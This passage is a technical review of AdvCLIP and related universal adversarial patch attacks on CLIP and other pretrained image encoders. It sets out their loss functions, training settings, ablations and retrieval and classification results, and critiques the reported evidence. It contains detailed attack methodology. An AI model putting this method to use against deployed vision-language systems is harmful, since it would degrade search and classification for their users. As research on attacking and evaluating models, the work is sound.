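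$$c\big(E_v(x+\delta),E_t(t)\big)\neq c\big(E_v(x),E_t(t)\big)$$

For a classifier $f$, the goal is $f(E_v(x+\delta))\neq f(E_v(x))$. The attacker can't train on either condition without knowing $c$ or $f$. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a condition that involves only the encoder, requiring the altered image's embedding to differ from the clean image's. Changing almost any pixel would satisfy this. The attack's success depends on how far the embedding moves and in which direction, and both depend on the training loss.

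AdvCLIP needs pairs of images and captions to train its patch, and each training run takes them from one of four datasets: NUS-WIDE, Pascal-Sentence, Wikipedia or XmediaNet. The pairs also have category labels, but none of AdvCLIP's loss formulas uses them. In the threat model, the attacker trains the patch on surrogate data that differ from the victim's data, but some of the tests use the same dataset for both.

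### Pasting the patch

The generator $G$ receives one noise input $z$, which stays the same throughout training, and a mask $m$ puts its output into the image:

$$\tilde x=x\odot(1-m)+G(z)\odot m$$

The mask is a grid the size of the image, with ones in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch replaces the image's pixels in that corner and leaves the rest unchanged. In the chain rule from the previous section, the factor $\partial x'/\partial\delta$ becomes the mask, so the generator learns only from gradients at the patch's pixels.

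Replacing pixels with a patch has an advantage over adding a faint pattern to the whole image. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* that an added pattern has to be clipped wherever a pixel leaves the valid range, which happens differently in each image, while a pasted patch stays the same in every image. They suggest this may partly explain why universal patches did more damage than universal patterns in their tests.

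Zhou and colleagues set the perturbation budget to 0.03 and describe it as the "noise percentage of each sample". In their formulas, however, the budget limits the norm of the change, which would make little sense for a patch whose pixels can take any value. If 0.03 is a share of the area, the patch covers about 1,505 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or a square of about 39 by 39. Zheng and colleagues read it the same way and used 38 by 38. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also fits the area reading. That paper, by largely the same team, introduced AdvEncoder, a closely related attack on image-only encoders, and called the same 0.03 the "patch size".

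The team chose the bottom right corner because people are less likely to notice a patch there, and they trained and tested the patch only in that position. A printed patch would appear at different places, sizes and angles, which their experiments don't cover.

### Pushing the image away from its own caption

The generator's total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G=10\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+5\,\mathcal{L}_{tpd}+\mathcal{L}_q+\mathcal{L}_{gan}$$

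The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ and the topology-deviation loss $\mathcal{L}_{tpd}$ make the patch harmful, while the quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ and the GAN loss $\mathcal{L}_{gan}$ make it less conspicuous.

The adversarial loss is the sum of two parts, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\mathcal{L}_{av}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{at}$, with $\lambda=1$. The second compares the altered image $\tilde x_i$ with captions:

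$$\mathcal{L}_{at}=\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{Sim}(E_v(\tilde x_i),E_t(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{Sim}(E_v(\tilde x_i),E_t(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

This is CLIP's contrastive loss for one image, without the minus sign, so minimising it reverses what CLIP learned. In the three-caption example from the background section, the attack lowered the true caption's probability from 0.997 to 0.090, which would lower $\mathcal{L}_{at}$ from about −0.003 to about −2.4. The other part, $\mathcal{L}_{av}$, has the same form but uses clean images in place of captions. Minimising it makes the altered image a poor match for its original.

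Zhou and colleagues include both parts because images and texts are distributed differently in the shared space. In their example, a dog picture moves far enough among the image embeddings that a classifier labels it a cat, but it stays closest to captions about dogs. An attack that moved images only relative to other images could therefore break classification and leave retrieval intact.

The AdvCLIP paper describes Sim as a cosine distance, but the loss works only if Sim is a cosine similarity. If Sim were a distance, defined as 1 minus similarity, a successful attack would raise the loss. In the same example, the true caption starts at a distance of 0.2 and the wrong ones at 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a loss of about −7.3. After the attack, the distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the loss is about −0.4. A generator that minimised this version would learn to keep each image close to its caption.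 In the AdvEncoder paper, Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same formula and correctly call the function a cosine similarity, so the wording in the AdvCLIP paper is probably a slip.

The AdvEncoder paper leaves the image's own match out of the sum in the denominator, but the AdvCLIP paper doesn't mention this exclusion. If the sum includes the match, the slope of the loss with respect to the true caption's similarity is $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the true caption's probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope in the example is 0.03 before the attack, when $p$ is 0.997, and 9.1 after it. Training would start slowly on images that CLIP matches confidently and speed up once the match began to fail. With the match excluded, the slope would be 10 throughout. In both versions, minimising the loss also pulls the altered image toward the other captions in the sum, most strongly toward the ones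 it already resembles.

### The neighbourhood graph

The topology-deviation loss concerns how images are arranged relative to one another. If the patch moved every image embedding in the same way, leaving them all equally far from their captions, every image's score in a search for "a dog" would fall by a similar amount, and pictures of dogs could still come first. To spoil the search, the attacker also has to change how the images rank.

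Zhou and colleagues record this order in a neighbourhood graph. For each sample $j$, the graph holds the probability that another sample $i$ is its neighbour:

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings and $\rho_j$ is the distance from sample $j$ to its nearest neighbour. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so no weight is negative. Subtracting $\rho_j$ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 2 even if it is far away, which keeps isolated samples connected to the rest of the graph.

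For example, a sample might have three neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The nearest distance is 0.2, so the weights are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.8, gives the probabilities. The table compares these probabilities with the results of two possible effects of a patch. The patch could reverse the order of the neighbours, or it could move all the altered images to the same point, making every distance zero.

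| | Distance before | Weight before | Probability before | After reversal | After collapse to one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Neighbour B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Neighbour C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| Cross-entropy with the clean graph | | | 1.078 | 1.163 | 1.099 |

Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, compares the clean probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$ and is lowest when the two agree. AdvCLIP computes it twice, comparing the graph of the altered images with the graph of the clean images and then with the graph of the clean captions. If $\mathcal{L}_{tp}$ is the cross-entropy between two graphs, the loss is

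$$\mathcal{L}_{tpd}=-\Big(\mathcal{L}_{tp}\big(E_v(\tilde x),E_v(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{tp}\big(E_v(\tilde x),E_t(t)\big)\Big)$$

Because of the minus sign, minimising $\mathcal{L}_{tpd}$ increases the difference between the graphs. In the example, reversing the neighbours lowers the image part of the loss from −1.078 to −1.163. Collapsing all images to one point lowers it only to −1.099, so this loss favours a scrambled order over a single tight cluster.

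These changes are small because the weights change little with distance. Even after the topology loss is multiplied by its weight of 5, the reversal lowers the total loss by only about 0.4, while the fall in $\mathcal{L}_{at}$ in the three-caption example lowers it by about 24. Both examples are artificial, and the code may sum the cross-entropy over a whole batch of images, which would make it larger. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the topology loss has as much influence as its weight suggests.

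Training a generator on relations between samples predates AdvCLIP. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduced a generator for targeted attacks on image classifiers, with a loss term based on "neighbourhood connectivity" meant to make the altered images match the arrangement of samples in a target class. AdvCLIP instead uses a similar comparison to make the altered images lose their original arrangement.

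### The quality loss and the discriminator

The quality loss is the Euclidean distance between the altered and the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2$$

Minimising the quality loss makes the patch more like the pixels it covers. One fixed patch can't match the corner of every photograph, so this term alone would produce something like an average of many corners. The term has a weight of only 1, but its values can be large. A patch of 39 by 39 pixels has 4,563 colour values. If they differ from the originals by about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the quality loss is about 20, which is similar to the whole adversarial contribution in the example above.

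The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is clean. It learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\sum\big(\log D(x)+\log(1-D(\tilde x))\big)$$

A discriminator that gives every image 0.5 has a loss of about 1.39 per pair. If it gives the clean image 0.9 and the altered one 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.33. The generator's part of the contest is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gan}=\log\big(1-D(\tilde x)\big)$$

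which falls as the discriminator becomes more inclined to accept the altered image as clean. Zhou and colleagues expect the contest to make altered images "visually indistinguishable from the real ones". They also describe adversarial patches as visible, and they report neither a test with human viewers nor a numerical measure of how natural the results look.

Every altered image in a training step has the same patch in the same corner, so the discriminator only has to detect one pattern in one place. Once it does so reliably, $D(\tilde x)$ is close to 0, where $\mathcal{L}_{gan}$ is nearly flat and gives the generator little gradient. AdvCLIP's published formula doesn't use the steeper alternative that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. If the code follows the formula, the discriminator may have had little effect on the finished patch.

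### Training settings

Zhou and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to train the generator and the discriminator for 20 passes over the surrogate data, with 16 pairs per batch and an initial learning rate of 0.0002 for both networks. They attacked five versions of CLIP, two with convolutional image encoders (ResNet50 and ResNet101) and three with transformer image encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14).

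AdvCLIP tests batch sizes from 4 to 128 and uses 16 to balance attack strength against computation. The batch size probably also determines how many samples each image is compared with. If the losses draw these samples from the current batch, a batch of 16 gives each image 15 wrong captions and 15 possible neighbours, while a batch of 4 gives it three of each. Zheng and colleagues consider this sensitivity to batch size a weakness of AdvCLIP. Their own method processes samples one at a time, so it needs no batch size.

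The team also varied the size of the patch and chose 0.03 as a good balance between a small patch and a strong attack. They report no experiments that vary the weights of 10 and 5, or the balance between images and captions inside each loss.

### The ablation

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what the adversarial loss and the topology loss each contribute, removing them separately, then together. They used one version of CLIP, with the ResNet50 encoder, and NUS-WIDE as surrogate data. The victim's task was retrieval on Pascal-Sentence and Wikipedia. The version without either loss is a useful control because training then optimises the patch only for appearance, so any remaining damage comes from covering a corner of the picture.

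AdvCLIP concludes that the adversarial loss alone gives a weak attack and that the two losses work best together. The results appear only as charts, and the paper's description of the chart labels is inconsistent. According to the text, "Adv_only" means the adversarial loss was removed and "Tp_only" means the topology loss was removed, but the names and the conclusion about the adversarial loss imply the opposite. It is therefore unclear which loss did worse by itself, though the combination beats either one under both readings.

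Later results raise doubts about how well the topology loss works. Zheng and colleagues write that it "fails to generate stable attack effects". They trained AdvCLIP patches on 1,000 images from Flickr30K and applied them to the whole test set. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, R@1 for retrieving captions fell from 82.2% to 2.3%, but R@1 for retrieving images fell only from 62.1% to 20.0%. The right image still appeared in the top ten results for 64.4% of text searches, compared with 91.9% without the attack. This is what we would expect if the patch moves images away from their captions but leaves much of their order intact, which the topology loss is supposed to prevent.

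They found the same imbalance in one version of their own attack, which cut R@1 to 1.6% for captions and 25.9% for images. They attribute it to the attack pushing images away from similar texts without disturbing how the images are arranged relative to each other. This is plausible, but their appendix swaps the main text's descriptions of the two versions, so it is unclear which one produced these numbers.

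Zhou and colleagues present a generative adversarial network as the core of AdvCLIP, but none of their published ablations removes the discriminator, so their results don't show what the adversarial training contributes. AdvEncoder offers indirect evidence, because it has nearly the same generator setup and the same kind of adversarial loss but no discriminator, and it replaces the neighbourhood graph with a loss on fine image texture. Its patches still severely degraded classification and image search. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) introduces a more recent attack on public encoders, also without a discriminator. It uses a generator and a frozen encoder to make the embeddings of altered images imitate that of a "threat image", with a separate consistency loss to preserve image quality. A discriminator is evidently not necessary for this kind of attack, though it could still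 improve the patch's appearance.

### The argument for a generative network

Zhou and colleagues justify the generative network with an argument about decision boundaries. A classifier divides the embedding space into regions, one for each class, and an attack succeeds when it moves an image out of its region. But the victim trains a new head, whose boundaries are slightly different, so an image that had only just left its region might end up back inside, while one far from its region would stay outside.

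Suppose an altered picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to the text for dogs and 0.31 to the text for cats, so CLIP labels it a cat. If the victim's head adds 0.02 to the score for dogs, the label is correct again. If the attack had lowered the similarity for dogs to 0.10, the label would still be cat after the same shift. Distance from the boundary therefore protects an attack against small changes in the head, as long as the embedding moves in a direction that the head responds to. Zhou and colleagues make this qualification in the AdvEncoder paper, noting that a large perturbation may only move an image around within its own class.

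The claim that a generative adversarial network creates the distance is the weaker part of the argument. AdvCLIP argues that because such networks can generate samples that share salient features, they should be able to produce a patch with "strong commonality". *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says only that generative models are "believed" to have properties that help attacks transfer. In AdvCLIP, the discriminator's loss contains no embeddings or classes. It measures only whether an image looks unaltered, so it does not push the image away from its class.

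With a fixed noise input, AdvCLIP's generator produces one patch at a time, and that patch is a list of 4,563 colour values. An attacker could adjust those values directly and reach any patch the generator can produce. The generator can still change which patches are easy to reach in training, because its layers produce some patterns more readily than others. Only experiments can show whether this helps.

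The loss more likely explains the distance. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks that seek the smallest change that causes an error from attacks that do as much damage as possible within a fixed budget. The original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds on the smallest-change approach, since each correction is just large enough to move one image across the boundary. AdvCLIP's adversarial loss keeps falling as an image moves further from its caption, so training keeps moving the image away even after it has crossed the boundary. An attacker could minimise the same loss without a generator.

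Zhang and colleagues also collected fooling rates, defined as for GAP, for universal attacks on ImageNet classifiers. On VGG-16, two methods that optimise the perturbation directly reached 94.3% and 97.4%, the second with a loss based on cosine similarity, compared with 83.7% for GAP and 77.6% for NAG. On AlexNet, NAG and both direct methods scored between 96% and 97%. The attacker had full access to these classifiers, so the tests don't measure whether a perturbation still works after the model gets a new head. They do contradict the idea that generators find stronger universal perturbations in general.

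The AdvCLIP paper supports the boundary argument with a diagram and successful attacks on downstream tasks, but it doesn't measure how far the altered images lie from any boundary. In the AdvEncoder paper, Zhou and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, to plot actual embeddings from their attack and an older one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The plots of the older attack show that images that had left their class in the encoder were correctly classified again after fine-tuning. AdvEncoder's altered images formed a separate cluster, away from all the normal images.

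These plots are weak evidence that the generator helps. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together, so long distances between points can mislead. The older attack also has no generator and uses a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect.

AdvEncoder's ablation provides a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues optimised a patch directly with the same loss and compared it with the generator's patch. They report that the generator plays an important role, but again show the results only in charts, without numbers in the text. This is the best published support for using a generator in this family of attacks. However, the ablation used image-only encoders, and neither version had a discriminator, so it doesn't support AdvCLIP's use of one.

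Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct challenge to the boundary argument. They have no generator or discriminator and build their patch from steps that only just cross a boundary. For an image with true caption $y$, let $f_i$ be the similarity between the image and caption $i$. The smallest step that makes a wrong caption $l$ draw level with the true one is approximately

$$r=\frac{(f_y-f_l)\,(\nabla f_l-\nabla f_y)}{\lVert\nabla f_y-\nabla f_l\rVert_2^2}$$

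The fraction is the gap between the two similarities divided by how quickly that gap closes as the pixels change. The program repeats such steps until the ten most similar wrong captions all outrank the true one, then goes 2% further. It adds the result to the shared patch and moves on to the next image. If the patch already makes all ten wrong captions outrank the true one for an image, that image adds nothing to the patch.

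The boundary-crossing patch also worked well on fine-tuned models, which suggests that distance beyond the boundary is not the only thing that lets a patch work with a new head. Zheng and colleagues tested 18 of these models, which combined three versions of CLIP, three datasets, and retrieval and classification. As in AdvCLIP's tests, CLIP stayed frozen and only the added layers were new. Both patches were trained on the same 1,000 images and had the same size and position. The boundary-crossing patch lowered scores more than AdvCLIP's did on 35 of 36 measures and tied on the other. With ViT-B/16 on the Wikipedia dataset, classification accuracy fell from 64.0% to 28.0% under AdvCLIP and to 7.1% under the boundary-crossing patch. The closest result apart from the tie was image retrieval on NUS-WIDE with ViT-L/14, where R@1 fell from 61.2% to 50.1% under AdvCLIP and to 48.6% under the boundary-crossing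 patch.

A patch can therefore keep working with a new head even if no generative network was used to make it. The comparison is weaker evidence about the role of distance. A single patch has to work on 1,000 images, so the steps that move the most resistant image across its boundaries may move the others well past theirs, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how far the images ended up. They also trained the AdvCLIP patches themselves. Their own method took about 18 hours for 50 passes over the images, which they acknowledge is longer than AdvCLIP needs, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

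## What AdvCLIP does to retrieval and classification

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvCLIP's patch on image-text retrieval and image classification, keeping CLIP frozen and training a new head for each task. For retrieval, they trained a patch on each of four surrogate datasets for each of five CLIP encoders, then tested every patch on all four datasets. For classification, they used only the patches trained on NUS-WIDE and XmediaNet, but tested them on eight datasets, the four from retrieval plus CIFAR-10, STL10, ImageNet and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Each task therefore has 80 combinations of encoder, surrogate data and victim data.

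The retrieval datasets differ greatly in size. Zeng and Mao (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Vision-Language Pre-trained Model ...*, used 800 training pairs for Pascal-Sentence, 2,157 for Wikipedia, 8,000 for NUS-WIDE and 32,000 for XmediaNet. In all four, a retrieved item counts as correct if it shares the query's category, even if it comes from a different pair.

### How far the scores fall

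The best-known AdvCLIP result uses NUS-WIDE as surrogate data and Pascal-Sentence as the victim's data. Zhou and colleagues report that mean average precision falls by 67.0 points for retrieving captions and 58.5 for retrieving images with the ResNet50 encoder, and by 66.0 and 65.5 points with ViT-B/16. Their tables list only these drops, not the clean scores. Zeng and Mao reached 69.8% for captions and 69.2% for images on Pascal-Sentence with their own retrieval head on CLIP's ResNet50. If AdvCLIP's victim started near that level, the patch reduced its scores to about 3% for captions and 11% for images.

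AdvCLIP often harms image retrieval much less than caption retrieval. When NUS-WIDE is both the surrogate and the victim dataset, ResNet50 loses 45.2 points on caption retrieval but 17.0 on image retrieval, and ViT-L/14 loses 45.5 and 5.3. Only ViT-B/16, of the five encoders, loses more than 50 points on both tasks in this setting. An attacker who patches images to disrupt a text search needs image retrieval to fail, so averaging the two losses would exaggerate the threat.

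Classification accuracy falls by an average of 60 points with either surrogate, which supports the paper's statement that the average drop is over 55. The drop varies widely, and for patches trained on NUS-WIDE and tested on STL10, it ranges from 11.6 points with ResNet101 to 95.6 with ViT-B/16. These attacks are untargeted, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* argues that such attacks often lack practical impact because the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

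### What the retrieval figures measure

The retrieval figures are probably not mean average precision, although the paper calls them that. Mean average precision over a few hundred queries should rarely be a round number, because each query's average precision can be almost any fraction. But with NUS-WIDE, Pascal-Sentence or Wikipedia as surrogate data, every drop on Pascal-Sentence is a multiple of 0.5 points, which is the value of one query in the usual 200-pair test set if each query is scored as right or wrong. The drops on Wikipedia, which has 462 test pairs, also match whole numbers of queries, apart from rounding.

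This pattern would appear if the score marked each query as right or wrong, for example by checking only whether the first result has the correct category. Like R@1, such a score would be sensitive to correct results dropping just below first place.

The same arithmetic suggests that some results for XmediaNet patches are mislabelled. For every encoder except ResNet50, the drops listed for NUS-WIDE fit Wikipedia's 462 queries, those for Pascal-Sentence fit a much larger test set, and those for Wikipedia fit Pascal-Sentence's 200 queries. This doesn't affect averages over the four victim datasets, which don't depend on the order of the rows.

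### Encoders and surrogate datasets

The table gives the average drop in points for each encoder, calculated from AdvCLIP's published results. The retrieval columns average over both directions and four victim datasets, and the classification columns average over eight victim datasets.

| Encoder | Retrieval, NUS-WIDE patch | Retrieval, XmediaNet patch | Retrieval, Wikipedia patch | Retrieval, Pascal patch | Classification, NUS-WIDE patch | Classification, XmediaNet patch |
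|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
| ResNet101 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.6 | 44.9 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 80.3 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 65.2 | 73.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 51.9 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are more susceptible to the patch than ResNets is too broad. ViT-B/16 is very vulnerable in most tests, but with the NUS-WIDE patch, ViT-B/32 loses less than ResNet50 on three of the four retrieval datasets, and ViT-L/14 has the smallest average loss of all five encoders. With the XmediaNet patch, even ViT-B/16 has the smallest average loss in classification. Its accuracy on STL10 falls by 20.9 points, compared with 95.6 points with the NUS-WIDE patch.

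The same encoder can therefore look fragile or fairly robust depending on the patch. Some of this variation may be due to chance in training the generator. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between encoders mean little.

The two classification columns also aren't closely comparable, because the victims' clean accuracy differs between them. The fooling rate minus the drop in accuracy equals the clean error rate, so clean accuracy can be calculated from the published figures. For ResNet101 on GTSRB, it is 75.6% in the NUS-WIDE tests and 90.5% in the XmediaNet tests. The patch can't change clean accuracy, so the victims' heads or test images must have differed between the two sets of tests.

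The paper also concludes that larger surrogate datasets tend to produce stronger attacks. The retrieval results clearly support this for ResNet50, where the patches trained on the two larger datasets do about twice as much damage as the others. They contradict it for ViT-L/14, where the Wikipedia patch beats the NUS-WIDE patch on all four victim datasets and the Pascal patch beats it on three, although Pascal-Sentence has a tenth as many training pairs as NUS-WIDE. For ViT-B/16, the largest surrogate dataset produces the weakest patch.

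The comparison also gives generators more training on larger datasets. With 20 passes in batches of 16 pairs, and assuming the usual dataset sizes, a generator gets 1,000 updates on Pascal-Sentence and 40,000 on XmediaNet. A fair test would give every generator the same number of updates. The datasets also differ in content, with 200 categories in XmediaNet and 10 in NUS-WIDE, so size may not explain the results.

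The paper's results support its remaining conclusion, that the victim's own dataset isn't always the best surrogate, so an attacker evidently doesn't need images from it. Against ResNet50 on Pascal-Sentence, a patch trained on Pascal-Sentence lowers the score by an average of 31.0 points, while one trained on NUS-WIDE lowers it by 62.8.

### The baselines

AdvCLIP outperforms all seven other attacks tested in the paper by a wide margin, but most of them are poor comparisons. Five are faint universal patterns spread over the whole image, including the original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. These five were designed for image-only networks, so their objectives don't involve captions. On ResNet50 with Pascal-Sentence, none of the five lowers either retrieval score by more than 8.0 points. Zhou and colleagues don't state the pixel budget they gave these attacks.

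Co-Attack, an attack designed for vision-language models, computes a separate perturbation for each image. To compare it with a universal attack, Zhou and colleagues picked one of its perturbations at random and applied it to every test image. That perturbation still lowered ViT-B/16's scores on Pascal-Sentence by 14.5 and 5.0 points. This tests how well a perturbation made for one image works on others, a use Co-Attack was not designed for.

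The closest comparison is Adv-Patch, an ordinary adversarial patch from 2017 that has no generator:

| Drop in retrieval score (captions / images) | Adv-Patch | AdvCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Pascal-Sentence | 30.0 / 20.5 | 67.0 / 58.5 |
| ResNet50, Wikipedia | 9.1 / 10.6 | 45.2 / 43.7 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal-Sentence | 15.0 / 16.0 | 66.0 / 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16, Wikipedia | 27.1 / 19.7 | 54.8 / 62.3 |

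AdvCLIP leads by 28 to 51 points. Both attacks use a patch, so the lead doesn't come from the type of perturbation. It could come from AdvCLIP's loss, which pushes images away from their captions, or from the generative network, and this comparison can't separate the two. The boundary-crossing patch from the previous section, which uses captions but no generator, is a stronger baseline.

Some of the older attacks slightly improved retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these perturbations happened to make the images more like CLIP's training data. Chance is a simpler explanation for small improvements on Pascal-Sentence, where one extra correct query adds half a point. Zhou and colleagues also attribute CLIP's robustness to its 400 million training pairs, but AdvCLIP's success shows that this robustness is limited.

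### Task transfer without model transfer

Zhou and colleagues tested each patch on the same encoder they used to train it, changing only the head, the data and sometimes the task. The results are therefore evidence of transfer between tasks, but they don't show what a ResNet50 patch would do to ViT-B/16 or another company's model. An attacker would have to know or guess which version of CLIP the victim had downloaded.

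Although the attack transfers across tasks, the victim models are fairly close to what the patch is trained against. The training loss changes the image's final embedding, which both the retrieval head and the classifier take as input. A small head can rescale and recombine the values in a damaged embedding, but it has no access to the original image. Detectors and captioning models often use features from earlier layers, which retain information about where things are in the image. AdvCLIP describes a patch that can fool "all the downstream tasks", but its experiments cover only retrieval and classification.

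The victims in these tests also never fine-tune the encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes such attacks more strictly, as ones that still work after fine-tuning. The evidence on that point comes from attacks on image-only encoders.

### AdvEncoder and fine image detail

Zhou and colleagues developed AdvEncoder for encoders that learn from unlabelled pictures, without captions. Its generator produces either a faint pattern, with a limit of 10/255 per pixel, or a patch covering 3% of the image. Its main addition is a loss on high-frequency content, meaning edges, texture and other fine detail:

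$$\mathcal{L}_{hfc}=-\lVert H(\tilde x)-H(x)\rVert_2$$

The filter $H$ removes the smooth parts of an image and keeps the fine detail, so minimising this loss makes the detail of the altered image $\tilde x$ as different as possible from that of the original $x$. An encoder provides no class labels to guide the attack, so Zhou and colleagues use the change in texture as a substitute, reasoning that neural networks rely heavily on texture. This loss has five times the weight of the one that moves the embedding. But it depends only on pixels, so changing the texture lowers it whether or not the encoder responds to the change.

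AdvEncoder's tests cover fourteen methods of training an encoder, all with the small ResNet18 architecture. Averaged over all 224 settings, the reported attack success rate is 76% for the faint pattern and 91% for the patch. A later paper on defences, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), defines attack success rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes, and AdvEncoder's figures fit that definition. The rate can't be a drop in accuracy, because the patch reaches 99.1% against a model that classifies only 56.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly.

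Under this definition, a patch that makes the model give every picture the same label gets a higher rate when there are more classes. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the pictures already had that label, so the rate is about 90%. With 100 such classes, it is about 99%. For encoders trained on ImageNet and patches trained on CIFAR-10, AdvEncoder's rates are 88% to 92% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 98% to 99% on its 100-class selection from ImageNet. The patch may well be making the model assign almost every picture to one class, which would also fit the separate cluster of altered images in the paper's plots. If so, the higher rate on ImageNet isn't a sign of a stronger attack.

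AdvEncoder also damages image-to-image search. On traffic signs, six encoders had a mean average precision over the top ten results of 83.8% to 93.9% before the attack. The faint pattern lowered this to 30.7% to 45.8%, and the patch lowered it to 10.1% to 13.6%. On STL10, however, the two forms of the attack did similar damage.

The baselines are stronger in the AdvEncoder tests than in the AdvCLIP tests. On STL10, the ordinary patch changed between 34.6% and 79.0% of predictions, compared with 82.4% to 90.7% for AdvEncoder's patch. Zhou and colleagues gave the older attacks a complete classifier trained on the encoder's original data, which AdvEncoder didn't need.

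AdvEncoder's tests also allowed the victim to retrain the whole encoder, which AdvCLIP's threat model rules out. The researchers fully fine-tuned encoders trained with MoCo v2+ on ten classes from each of the four datasets. They report that AdvEncoder still performed very well, but show this result only in charts. Zhou, Li and colleagues attribute such results to the stability of the encoder's parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes them little, so the attacker still knows most of the victim's network, much as in a white-box attack. CLIP might behave the same way, but this test didn't include it.

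### Fine-tuned vision transformers

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence on fine-tuning. Its attack, DTA, computes a new perturbation for each image without a generator, with the same limit of 10/255 as AdvEncoder's faint pattern. The attacker has the original encoder and the image to be altered, but not the fine-tuned model.

A vision transformer represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to small squares of the picture. DTA lowers the average similarity between the clean and altered tokens at a chosen layer $k$:

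$$\mathcal{L}^k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\;f^k(x')_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens and $f^k(x)_t$ is token $t$ at layer $k$. The attack starts with the first layer and stops if the average similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks all layers from a third of the way up, finds the four whose tokens changed most, and starts again on only those four. The search is useful because the most vulnerable layers depend on how the encoder was trained. Attacks work best on the first few layers of an encoder trained with MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images, but on the middle layers of one trained with DINO, another method that learns from unlabelled images.

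Zheng, Ma and colleagues attacked versions of these encoders that they had adapted to ten image datasets. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze the original weights and train small added modules. The table gives DTA's average attack success rate, which here means the share of all test images that the attacked model misclassifies, including those it would misclassify without the attack.

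| How the encoder learned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (labelled images) | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Average | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DTA's rates are 91.9%, 89.9% and 74.8%. The first two are close to the 90% error rate of a classifier that guesses among the dataset's ten classes. In those two cases, the fine-tuned models have lost nearly all their ability to recognise the altered images, even though the attacker never saw their new weights.

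Zheng, Ma and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave a model more exposed than full fine-tuning, because the attacker knows all the frozen weights. Under the DTA attack, the whole difference comes from the DINO encoder. It is clearest on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where DINO's error rate is 37.1% after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer. The other two encoders show almost no difference on average, perhaps because the attack is already near its limit. PAP, a weaker universal attack, leaves more room for a difference. Its average error rate is 50.7% after full fine-tuning, 63.2% with LoRA and 66.5% with AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning can evidently reduce the attack's effect, but not reliably.

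DTA fits each perturbation to one image, which gives it an advantage over AdvCLIP. The advantage is small when the universal attack suits the encoder. Against a fine-tuned object detector built on an MAE encoder, DTA lowered mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6, and the universal attack PAP lowered it to 35.7.

### Tasks that need more than the final embedding

Detection and segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, are harder tests of task transfer than retrieval because they depend on where objects are in the image. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 20 models built on CLIP for segmentation, detection, captioning and question answering. Like DTA, their attack alters each picture separately and pushes its tokens away from their clean values, but it targets every layer of CLIP's image encoder at once. It changes each pixel by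 at most 8/255.

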